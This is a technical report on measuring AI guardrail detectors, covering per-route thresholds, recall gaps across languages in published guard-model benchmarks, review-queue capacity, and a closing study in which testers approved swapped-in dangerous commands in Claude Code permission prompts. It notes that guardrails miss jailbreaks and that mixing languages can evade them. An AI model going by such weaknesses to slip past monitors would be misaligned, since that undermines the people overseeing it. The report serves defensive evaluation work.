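Pooling can also hide the slice that most needs attention. If the small route's true precision is 12.5%, the pooled estimate of 31% makes it look much better than it is. *Model-based metrics* (2021), which applied pooling to false positive rates and precision, warns that the estimates become correlated, so one bad assumption can shift the estimates for many small slices together. The raw counts should stay beside the pooled estimate. Pooling also requires similar slices, and the support chat and the coding assistant are too different to average.

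If the team tests all 300 slices for a change every week at the usual 5% level, about 15 will raise false alarms in a week when nothing has changed. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so a slice needs a p-value below 0.00017 to raise an alarm. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/300, the next with 0.05/299 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It is as strict about false alarms as Bonferroni's and finds slightly more real changes. Yang used Holm's version on four tests of whether a rule set and a judge miss actions independently. One test passed with a p-value of 0.046 but no longer passed after the correction raised it to 0.184.

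Those corrections suit a published claim better than a weekly monitor, where a false alarm wastes an hour of someone's time and a missed change may last for months. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. With a limit of 10%, the team finds the largest k for which k slices have p-values of at most 0.1 × k / 300. If 20 slices have p-values below 0.0067, it investigates all 20 and expects about two to be false. A simpler option is to test the 15 alarms again on the next week's data, which on average leaves fewer than one false alarm. No method will find a real change in a slice with only three flags.

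### A threshold for each route

The best threshold depends on how many wrongful denials the team considers as bad as one miss. Suppose it settles on 10 for both invented routes. The detector has three possible thresholds: a high one with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the current one with 80% and 0.5%, and a low one with 90% and 1.5%. The total harm in a week, measured in wrongful denials, is ten times the number of misses plus the number of harmless requests denied.

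| Threshold | Support chat | Coding assistant | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,499 | 8,098 | 12,597 |
| Present | 6,296 | 4,490 | 10,786 |
| Low | 14,387 | 3,470 | 17,857 |

The present threshold is the best single choice, but it is wrong for both routes. The chat should use the high threshold and the coding assistant the low one, which would lower the total by 26%, to 7,969. The team gave both routes the same costs and the detector performs equally well on both, but they need different thresholds because violations are 20 times as common on the coding assistant.

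The team only has to agree on a range for how many wrongful denials it would accept to catch one more violation. On the chat route, moving from the high threshold to the present one adds 20 wrongful denials for each extra violation caught, and moving from the present one to the low one adds 100, as calculated earlier. The high threshold is therefore best if the team would accept fewer than 20, the present one if it would accept between 20 and 100, and the low one if it would accept more than 100.

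Measuring recall and the false positive rate at each threshold on each route is hard. Many teams instead set a limit on false positives and choose the threshold that just meets it on the route's own harmless traffic. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses a method of this kind and notes that it doesn't guarantee recall, fairness between groups or a lighter workload. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset one detector's threshold on real users' prompts, its false positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%, because the earlier recall had depended on flagging far too many prompts. A low limit also requires many harmless examples, because at 0.5% only one prompt in a calibration set of 200 is above the threshold.

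A product team that chooses its own threshold may choose a lax one, because it hears from blocked customers but rarely from anyone about misses. A common threshold doesn't remove the risk of a lax threshold. In the example, it lets through twice as many violations on the coding assistant as the best threshold for that route would.

A central minimum deals with much of the problem. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes limits that an organisation can set for all its guardrail templates, so that nobody can save a less strict one. However, a project's own settings override the inherited limits and can switch them off, so the protection depends on who holds the administrator role. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a firmer arrangement, in which the organisation's, account's and application's guardrails all run and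 the strictest control applies. Administrators can also stop applications from using tags to exempt text, although the sample policy in that draft documentation leaves the tags in force. The false positives of the three guardrails also add up, as with the five checks above.

The minimum should be the laxest setting that the organisation would accept anywhere. If the minimum were the present threshold, the chat's cost would return to 6,296. A minimum threshold also can't ensure equal protection, because the same threshold can give a recall of 85% on one kind of violation and 54% on another. Someone outside the product team should therefore approve each route's stated costs, and the team should publish each route's measured recall next to its threshold.

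## Measuring each language separately

Suppose that 810 of the support chat's 900 weekly violations are in English and 90 are in a second language. The detector catches 85% of the English violations, about 689, and 35% of those in the second language, about 31. Overall recall is still 80% (720 of 900), but the second language accounts for about a third of the misses with only a tenth of the violations.

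The gateway's usual figures barely show a loss of recall in the second language. If the detector stopped working in that language, overall recall would fall to 76.5%, which is still inside the 73% to 89% range of the cheaper recall estimate described earlier. Block rates are also similar. If the second language accounts for 90,000 requests a week and the false positive rate is 0.5% in both languages, the gateway blocks 0.58% of English requests and 0.53% of second-language requests. Precision differs more, at 14.5% in English and 6.5% in the second language, but a lower prevalence in the second language would have the same effect.

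A modest sample is enough to show that recall may be lower in the second language. Reviewers who label 5,000 random allowed requests in that language should find about three violations. If recall there were 85%, as in English, they would find about 0.75 on average. Three violations are too few for a good estimate of recall, as explained in the section on routes, but they justify a closer look.

### How guard models score by language

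Most published comparisons between languages use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually multiplied by 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%. F1 also depends on the share of violations in the test set, because precision does, so it is a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

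*BabelSafe*, whose labels are discussed in the section on precision, is the most recent of these tests. It takes safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and uses language models to write test items in each document's language, rather than translating them. It has 51,000 items in 13 language settings, with Canadian French counted separately. Existing guardrails did badly on it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the plainly worded violations and 4% of those rewritten to sound like professional enquiries. gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads the operator's rule along with the text, caught 94% and 72% respectively.

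Language is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since many of the rules concern matters that a general safety model has never had to judge. The benchmark reports the existing guardrails' scores only for all languages combined. It gives results by language only for its own model, BabelGuard-7B, whose F1 on plainly worded requests ranges from 95 to 99. That model was trained on items written from the same rules, and all 13 settings are widely written languages such as Dutch, Korean and Turkish. The result shows that similar performance across such languages is possible, but not whether the same is true for Lao or Telugu.

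Differences between languages are much larger in Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*. They tested 13 guardrails on 1,341 messages in Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and on translations of the same messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores of six of the guardrails:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
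| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

In this test set, 76.6% of the messages are unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 86.7, which is higher than any score in the table. A high F1 is therefore no evidence that a guardrail avoids flagging harmless messages. Very low scores are more informative because they imply low recall. Any detector better than chance has a precision above 76.6% here, so WildGuard's F1 of 2.3 on Tamil means that it caught about 1.2% of the unsafe messages. AWS's guardrail caught about 0.3% of them.

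Some of these guardrails are out of date. Llama Guard 4 has replaced Llama Guard 3 and scores 27 points higher in Tamil and 1 point higher in Chinese. Newer multilingual models outperform WildGuard, which dates from 2024, in all four languages. Chua and colleagues tested AWS's service with its default settings, and AWS may have improved its models since then.

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) machine-translated 29,604 English prompts into nine Southeast Asian languages. Every language has the same prompts, so differences in results can't come from one language having easier topics. Recall on unsafe prompts fell from 58.8% in English to 49.6% in the other languages for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 59.7% to 29.4% for OpenAI's moderation service. Shan and Yang also report larger drops for jailbreaks, but they compare jailbreaks in all ten languages with ordinary unsafe prompts in English,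 so those drops combine the effects of the attack and the language.

The smallest model in the test, Llama Guard 3 1B, had a recall of 45% both in English and in the other languages. An operator comparing only recall gaps might prefer it, even though its precision on the full test set was no better than random flagging would give (36%, the same as the share of unsafe prompts). *BabelSafe* found the same thing, with recall and false positive rate both around 45% on every type of input. Equal recall across languages is useful only if the false positive rate in each language is low.

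The widest gap in a single model is on RTP-LX, a multilingual set derived from an English collection of toxic prompts. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reprints many results from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and adds a new model.

| F1 on RTP-LX prompts | English | Arabic | Other languages (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
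| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| OpenGuardrails | 90.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The gap between English and Arabic is 4 points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode, apparently because the model more often labels toxic text controversial rather than unsafe in Arabic. An operator who loosens a threshold because English-speaking users complain may therefore lose far more recall in other languages than in English, and should check every language first.

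Wang and Li's copy of the table doesn't show this. It gives loose mode scores of 91.6 in English and 88.1 in Arabic, which don't match Qwen's own report. Their model scores 99.0 in Arabic, 8.5 points higher than in English, which is surprising enough to need a test on other data. There is better evidence for Qwen3Guard's even scores across languages in strict mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a newer guard model, retested the 8B version on prompts from the multilingual benchmark PolyGuard (not the *POLY-GUARD* of the previous section) and got between 85.7 and 89.8 in every language.

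Lowering the threshold for the weaker language alone catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests from its speakers. Suppose it raised recall in the support chat's second language from 35% to 70% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. Each week, the gateway would catch about 31 more violations and wrongly block about 1,350 more requests. Harmless customers who write in that language would be four times as likely to be blocked as those who write in English. A better detector would raise recall without blocking more harmless requests, but whether one is feasible depends on what causes the gap between the languages.

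### Why results fall

One cause is a lack of training examples. Llama Guard's makers trained it mainly on English and warned that it might not work reliably in other languages. Even a model that already knows a language needs training examples in it. When Shan and Yang asked SeaLLM, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, to classify prompts, it caught 15% of the unsafe ones. After further training on 14,800 labelled prompts across ten languages, it caught 97%. This suggests that a fairly small amount of training data may close much of a gap, but the 97% is probably too high. All the safe prompts came from one public dataset and all the unsafe ones from others, so the model could partly learn to tell the datasets apart. Fomin's test on unseen datasets, described in the first section, shows how much such a score can drop.

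Translation affects the tests as well as the detectors. Chua and colleagues found that standard translation models often tone down toxic text or mistranslate slang. If a translator softens an insult but the test keeps the label "unsafe", a detector that correctly allows the softened text is wrongly counted as missing unsafe text. If the translator replaces slang with textbook language, the test may be easier than real messages. To limit both problems, language professionals in Singapore chose or wrote 20 reference translations per language, and the model that translated the rest was given the most relevant of these as examples. The Tamil versions may still be weaker than the others, but Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same text, so poor translation can't explain WildGuard's 2.3. A gateway that translates messages into English before checking them would have the same problem, because its detector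 would check the toned-down version.

Real users also write things that translated tests don't contain. In Singlish, "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) commonly expresses frustration, but most of the guardrails that Chua and colleagues tested flagged it as a serious self-harm risk. Such errors lower precision and affect people who have done nothing wrong. A test made only of translated violations would never reveal them.

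Many users mix languages in one message, and attackers can easily do the same, but some detectors handle mixed messages badly. *BabelSafe* includes results on two older sets of 315 unsafe prompts, one that translators put into nine languages and one in which each prompt switches between languages. Qwen3Guard 8B scored an F1 of 77 on the translated set and 56 on the mixed set, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80 and 63. The two sets may not be equally hard, and one multilingual model did slightly better on the mixed set.

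Policies also carry assumptions from the place where they were written. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes how government AI safety bodies from several countries tested two open-weight language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both of which have newer versions. The test covered ten languages, and Canadian researchers evaluated the Cantonese part in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to elicit a copyright violation involving T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright on Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there, but the original label would count a detector that allowed it as wrong. Before measuring a language, a team should have someone who knows the local law and customs review the written policy, because more labelling won't correct a wrong rule.

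English isn't always the best-protected language. In the same exercise, the models' answers were slightly safer overall in English than in other languages, but their answers to privacy prompts were acceptable less often in English. On those prompts, English trailed the best language by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These results are for the models alone, without a separate guardrail, but they are a good reason to measure every language instead of assuming which ones are weak.

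### Deciding which language a request is in

To report by language, the gateway first has to assign a language to each request, usually with a small classifier that looks at letters and common words. These classifiers are reliable on a paragraph but much less so on "ok", an order number or a sentence that is half Malay and half English. Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart. Vij and colleagues found that machine translation into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin, and that the models they tested confused Malay with similar languages. Software that confuses two languages when writing them is likely to mislabel them too.

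Language-classification errors distort the metrics most for small languages, because even a low error rate on a large language puts many requests in a small language's slice. Suppose the classifier assigns 2% of the support chat's English requests to the second language. Those 16,200 requests contain about 16 violations, of which the detector catches 14. Measured recall in the second language rises from 35% to 43%, and would reach 51% at an error rate of 5%. Errors in the other direction matter little. If 10% of second-language requests are classified as English, measured English recall falls only from 85% to about 84.5%.

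When the language classifier's confidence is below a set level, the gateway puts the request in a slice called "language unknown", and the team reports recall and precision for that slice as for any other. Many systems count these requests as English by default, which hides the messages that most need attention, because they will often include attempts to get past the guardrail by mixing languages. If the slice is large, the team can split it into requests with too little text and requests with several languages.

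In a chat, the gateway can often reduce the unknown share by using the whole conversation. A customer who has written three sentences in Tamil and then "ok" is probably still writing in Tamil. The country of the user's account is a poor substitute because it can't distinguish the four languages of the Singapore benchmark, or Dutch from French in Belgium. The log should also record the classifier's version and confidence, since a new version can suddenly move thousands of requests between slices.

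### Judges that are better at some languages

Labelling requests with a language model adds another source of error that varies by language. In the joint exercise, a model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people reviewed its judgements. The reviewers disagreed with the model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed on 5% or less. The amount of text available in each language can't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

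The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named person's hair, and the model explained how to do it and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the level of detail seemed to endorse the plan. Errors like this make the model's answers in a language look safer than they are.

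The disagreement percentages depend on the reviewers and the topics as well as the judge. Each national team reviewed between one and three languages, so a strict Japanese team would raise the Japanese figure just as a weak judge would. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the teams tested them, but the Cantonese test didn't include any. Although the Cantonese rate was low, the reviewers listed serious faults in the judge, including a failure to take the region into account. Few people checked each language, and the results come from a single run.

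Operators can still conclude that they should measure the judge's error rates in each language before using them to correct its counts. If the judge finds 90% of the missed violations in English but only half of those in the support chat's second language, correcting with the English rate would put recall in the second language at 49% when it is actually 35%. Measuring these rates properly requires people who read the language, and the next section covers how to find them.

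Human labels appear to vary less. In the *BabelSafe* check, the share of individual judgements that matched the benchmark's labels for model responses ranged from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese. The check covered only 20 responses per language, so this difference could easily be chance.

### The European reporting duty

The Digital Services Act, the EU law discussed in the section on precision, also requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures by language. It covers content moderation on online platforms such as social networks and doesn't require anything of organisations that run guardrails on language models, but it shows what happens when large companies have to publish these figures.

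Article 42(2)(c) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break down their accuracy indicators "by each official language of the Member States", of which there are 24. Each company used to choose its own format. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a regulation in force since July 2025 sets a common one, and the largest platforms report every six months. The common format includes accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports to use it appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the format gives researchers clearer information and makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

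That comparison is mostly impossible for results by language. In May 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight social-media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. LinkedIn gave figures for 22 (though a later passage of the study says it reported by country), and X for 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country.

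The table below shows the platforms' overall figures, as Trujillo and colleagues compiled them. The last column is a consistency check. If the three figures describe the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was violating. With accuracy A, precision P and recall r, mistakes make up 1 − A of the items. They consist of misses and mistaken flags, which gives:

share violating = (1 − A) / (1 − 2r + r/P)

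| Platform | Languages reported | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 24 | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 22 | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| X | 7 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | by country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Pinterest | none | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
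| Snapchat | by country | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (145%) |
| YouTube, user content | by country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of decisions. They may be averages over countries or come from separate samples, and the same could be true of other rows. If the figures for X, TikTok and Pinterest do each describe one set, then most of the items in it were violating. Most ordinary traffic on a social network is not violating, so the sets probably consisted of content that someone had already reported or a system had already flagged. Recall on such a set leaves out the violations nobody noticed. Facebook and Instagram report much lower recall, but their figures fit a set that resembles real traffic. Their figures may therefore be more realistic, and ranking the platforms by recall would lead to the wrong conclusion.

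YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The first figure would mean that its automated systems caught about one violating item in 670. Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast raises questions about how to interpret the figures. A difference in definitions seems more likely than a system that misses almost everything. YouTube's accuracy is still 98.9% because violations are rare. An operator who uses the European template for a gateway should leave out accuracy and instead state how the team drew its sample in each language.

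Some of the gaps in the reports have understandable causes. Snapchat says it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content, and that it used countries instead. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Pinterest's omission is due to the visual nature of its content. Other gaps look like carelessness. In a separate file on its moderators, TikTok used country codes for seven of the 24 languages, such as "ie" for Ireland instead of "ga" for Irish. The Commission's page lists a second round of reports for August 2026, which may have fixed some of these problems.

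Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks on each file before publication to catch wrong codes and missing languages. They also want the templates to allow controlled additions for cases that don't fit. A good first addition would be a row for content with no identifiable language, such as Snapchat's photos or order numbers sent alone in a support chat.

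## The review queue: load, capacity and age

Precision and recall both depend on human labels, and reviewers can produce only a limited number each week. When every request gets a verdict, the invented gateway sends its reviewers 7,306 flags a week, 5,216 from the support chat and 2,090 from the coding assistant. A reviewer handles 600 in a 40-hour week, or one every four minutes. A flag takes longer than the half-minute assumed earlier for labelling an allowed request because the reviewer also has to lift the block if it was a mistake.

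Twelve reviewers handle 7,200 flags a week, so the backlog grows by 106. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI output from overwhelming human reviewers, gives the general rule:

next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − capacity)

A 1.5% shortfall is easy to miss in the first week. After a year, the queue holds 5,512 flags, and a new flag at the back waits more than five days.

Thirteen reviewers can handle 7,800 items a week, so they keep up with the 7,306 that arrive. Their utilisation, the share of their time they are busy, is 7,306 / 7,800, or 94%.

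### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

For a single reviewer with utilisation u, when flags arrive at random and review times vary, the average number of flags waiting or under review is u / (1 − u). That is 1 flag at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, about 16 at 94% and 49 at 98%. The number climbs steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time to review flags that haven't arrived yet, so a backlog from a busy hour has to wait for later spare time. At 94% utilisation, there is little spare time.

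When 13 reviewers share one queue, a flag waits only if all 13 are busy. If flags arrived at random but at a steady rate during working hours, the average wait would be under four minutes. Long delays come from surges, because the team has capacity for only 494 extra flags a week.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait, steady arrivals | Time to clear 2,000 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | over 100% | grows without limit | never |
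| 13 | 94% | 3.7 minutes | 4.0 weeks |
| 14 | 87% | 1.1 minutes | 1.8 weeks |
| 15 | 81% | 0.5 minutes | 1.2 weeks |

If the reviewers work only on weekdays, about 2,087 flags build up over Saturday and Sunday. From Monday, 13 reviewers finish 1,560 flags a day while 1,044 new ones arrive, so they clear the weekend's backlog early on Friday.

On the invented gateway, a 7% rise in flags would use all the reviewers' spare capacity, and so would an extra 16 seconds per flag. If use of the coding assistant doubled, the gateway would need 16 reviewers. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, when people spend longer checking each piece of AI work, they move closer to capacity and everything else in the queue waits longer. Measuring recall also takes reviewers' time. The less labor-intensive estimate described earlier needs about 5,900 labels a week, or 49 hours of work, and the 13 reviewers have 33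 hours to spare.

The threshold determines how many reviewers are needed. Lowering the chat's threshold to raise its recall to 90% would produce 16,386 flags a week across the gateway, enough work for 28 reviewers. The separate thresholds recommended in the section on routes would produce 4,709, which nine reviewers could handle at 87% utilisation.

### Four ways to measure delay

Teams often report one number for delay, usually the average time that finished items waited. That number can stay low while part of the queue never moves. Suppose 12 reviewers always take the newest flag first. They decide most flags within hours, but each week 106 flags sink out of reach. After a year, the measures look like this:

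| Measure | What it covers | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | flags waiting now | 5,512 |
| Average waiting time | finished flags only, from flag to decision | 2 hours |
| Median item age | flags still waiting, time so far | 26 weeks |
| 95th percentile of item age | the same | 49 weeks |
| Oldest item | the same | 52 weeks |
| Share past a two-day deadline | flags that arrived in a given week | 1.5% |

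The average waiting time is the same in week 52 as in week 1 because it leaves out the flags that stay in the queue and are never reviewed. None of the reviewed flags missed the deadline, but nearly all the waiting ones did. As a share of the flags that arrived in a given week, 1.5% missed it, and a team can't improve that figure by ignoring old flags.

Median age should be reported with the other two age measures. If an attack added 6,000 new flags in one day, the median age would fall from 26 weeks to less than a day, even though every old flag would still be waiting.

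Little's law links queue length to waiting time:

average queue length = arrival rate × average waiting time

Little's law gives the average wait as the queue length divided by the arrival rate, so with 2,000 flags waiting and 7,306 arriving each week, the average wait is about 1.9 days. The law holds for any review order, provided that the queue isn't growing and every flag eventually leaves it. At the same arrival rate, a queue of 5,512 implies an average wait of 5.3 days, so if the reported average is two hours, some flags are not leaving.

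A better estimate of waiting time also uses the flags that are still waiting, since a flag that has waited three days will take at least three. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they solve it with survival analysis. The Kaplan-Meier method works out, for each day of waiting, what share of the flags that reached that day finished during it, and then multiplies the remaining shares together. Here is an example with 1,000 recent flags:

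| Day of waiting | Flags followed through that day | Finished during it | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| Second | 200 | 50 | 40% × 75% = 30% |
| Third | 50 | 10 | 30% × 80% = 24% |

After the first day, 400 flags remain. The second row leaves out 200 of them because they arrived only a day ago, and the third row leaves out 100 more for the same reason. About 24% of flags will wait more than three days, although 91% of the 660 finished flags took less than a day and none took more than three.

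The method assumes that reviewers will treat new flags as they treated older ones, an assumption that fails over a holiday. If the curve levels off above zero, reviewers will never open some of the flags.

### What unread flags do to precision and recall

Suppose reviewers on the support chat read the highest-scoring flags first and have read half of the week's 5,216 when the team calculates its weekly figures. That half contains 576 of the 720 violations.

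| | Labelled flags only | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Recall (with 180 misses) | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.23% | 0.50% |

Measured precision is too high because only 5.5% of the unread half are violations. Measured recall is too low because 144 correct flags haven't been counted yet. If half the reviewers were then absent and the rest read only the top quarter, measured precision would rise again even though the detector had not improved.

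Reading flags in order of arrival removes this bias but leaves a smaller one. On Monday morning, the weekend's flags have no labels, and neither do the hard cases that a reviewer has passed to a colleague. Both may differ from the rest. The team should therefore group flags by the week they arrived and treat each week's precision as provisional until nearly all of its flags have labels. (Labels made under an older policy are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

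The best remedy is to review a random share of flags on time, whatever their scores. This can be the random sample recommended in the section on precision, as long as reviewers take it first. Random sampling also combines well with reading high scores first. Suppose reviewers have read the whole top half of 5,216 flags and found 576 violations, and have found 11 more in a random 200 from the bottom half. The team adds 576 to 5.5% of 2,608 and divides by 5,216, which gives an estimated precision of 13.8%. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for 200 labels drawn from all the flags.

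*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo handles a similar problem, reviewing possible driving incidents involving its driverless cars. The method gives unbiased estimates even when reviewers have read only 10% of the cases. The first tier of reviewers discards clear false alarms and passes the rest to more expert colleagues, and each tier reads a random sample of what reaches it. On the support chat, the first tier might read 1,000 of the 5,216 flags and pass on 250, of which the second tier reads 100 and confirms 55. The estimate is 5,216 × 25% × 55%, or 717 violations, close to the true 720. The method assumes that the final human labels are correct. It also needs random selection at every tier, so the team can't use it on a queue sorted by score.

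Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first is doubtful when the gateway has already blocked the requests. Those flags are probably correct, so reviewing them only confirms the blocks. The wait mainly hurts customers whom the gateway blocked by mistake, and their flags tend to have lower scores. For a guardrail in shadow mode, the high-scoring flags are the urgent ones, because the violations have gone through.

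### Choosing what to send to people

A gateway doesn't have to send every flag to review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a social platform that receives more posts than its reviewers can read. For each post, an algorithm sees only the type, which could be anything from "video" to "text containing a sensitive word". It makes three decisions:

1. Keep the post up or remove it for now.
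2. Add the post to the review queue or not.
3. When a reviewer is free, choose the next post to review.

Lykouris and Weng aim to minimise two kinds of loss. If nobody reviews a post, the loss is r × ℓ, where r is the expected harm per hour of following the algorithm's best guess and ℓ is the number of hours people will keep viewing the post. If somebody reviews it, the loss is r for each hour it waits. They compare the total loss with that of an ideal system that has limited staff but no waiting.

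The algorithm removes a post if posts of its type are harmful on average. It adds the post to the queue only if β × r × ℓ is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β sets how long queues may get. For the next review, the algorithm picks the oldest post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

Suppose β × r × ℓ on the support chat is 300 for blocked payment questions and 40 for blocked insults. Once about 40 insults were waiting for review, the gateway would leave new ones blocked without review. It would keep sending payment questions to review until about 300 were waiting. In a surge, more cases would go without review, but the queues wouldn't grow past these limits.

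Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewing nothing and reviewing everything can both produce an excess loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. The excess loss of their algorithm grows no faster than the square root of that time, and they prove that no fixed rule in a broad class can improve on this rate. In a simulation where the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time, the algorithm stayed close to the ideal, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

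The proofs assume that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows how long each post will stay in view, and that a post does the same harm in every hour. The last assumption is doubtful even for social media. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that the harm depends on how many people view a post, and that this number is uncertain and changes over time. For a gateway, the difficulty is instead estimating how much a wrongful block harms a customer per hour. But even rough estimates would be better than sending every flag to a queue that is already full.

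*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can send doubtful ones to experts. The best policy sends a question if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below a threshold that depends on the current backlog. The system must learn its accuracy as it goes, but it gets a label only for questions it sends, and only after an expert has answered. If it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those questions and gets no labels to correct the estimate. The researchers avoid this by using a low estimate of accuracy until enough labels arrive. In tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could keep up, but was essential when they couldn't. The results assume that experts are always right.

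Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, describe a simpler arrangement in use at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, where a language model rechecks accounts that an older system has flagged as risky. The model acts only when it is most confident, automatically penalising about 10% of the flagged accounts more heavily and releasing some that it judges harmless. Uncertain accounts stay in the existing process, so the model adds no human reviews. The second check proposed earlier for the support chat would go further and cut the gateway's load to about 3,224 flags a week, which six reviewers could handle, but it would lower recall somewhat.

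A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system's mistakes were plausibly more concentrated among its low-confidence answers. Before buying a detector, an operator can check how many of its errors fall among its least confident verdicts.

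### Languages with few reviewers

In the support chat's second language, the gateway produces about 481 flags a week. If only one reviewer reads that language, they are busy 80% of the time, compared with 94% for the whole team. But because no colleague can step in, the average flag waits about 16 minutes even with steady arrivals, over four times as long as in the shared queue. If the reviewer takes a week off, the backlog takes four weeks to clear.

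Combined figures can hide a long delay in one language. If a language produced 4% of the flags and all of them waited a month, the median and 95th percentile waiting times might not change. Age and the share of flags past the deadline therefore need a separate row for each language.

A rule that always serves the longest queue can leave a small language with no reviews at all. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts, half of them harmful, and rarer videos, 95% of them harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The algorithm gets no labels for videos and leaves them all up. They fix this with a separate queue for posts whose labels the algorithm needs. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. A gateway could similarly reserve a few reviews a day for each language.

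The number of reviewers also limits how far a team can lower a threshold. Lowering it in the second language alone, as considered in the last section, would produce about 1,861 flags a week, enough work for four reviewers who read that language.

Measurement needs far fewer people than daily review. Checking a judge model's error rates in one language might take 300 labels, or 20 hours at four minutes each. A freelance translator or a colleague from another department could do that every quarter after some training on the policy. Companies with similar policies could also divide the languages among themselves, as the national teams did in the joint exercise described earlier. For daily review, it helps to hire people who read both English and the second language. They can review second-language flags first and English flags when there are none left, which keeps them busy and shortens the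 wait. Machine translation for English-speaking reviewers is a fallback because it often softens insults and mistranslates slang.

### What busy reviewers miss

So far every reviewer has been accurate, however long the day. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of people approving commands in Claude Code. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

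| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

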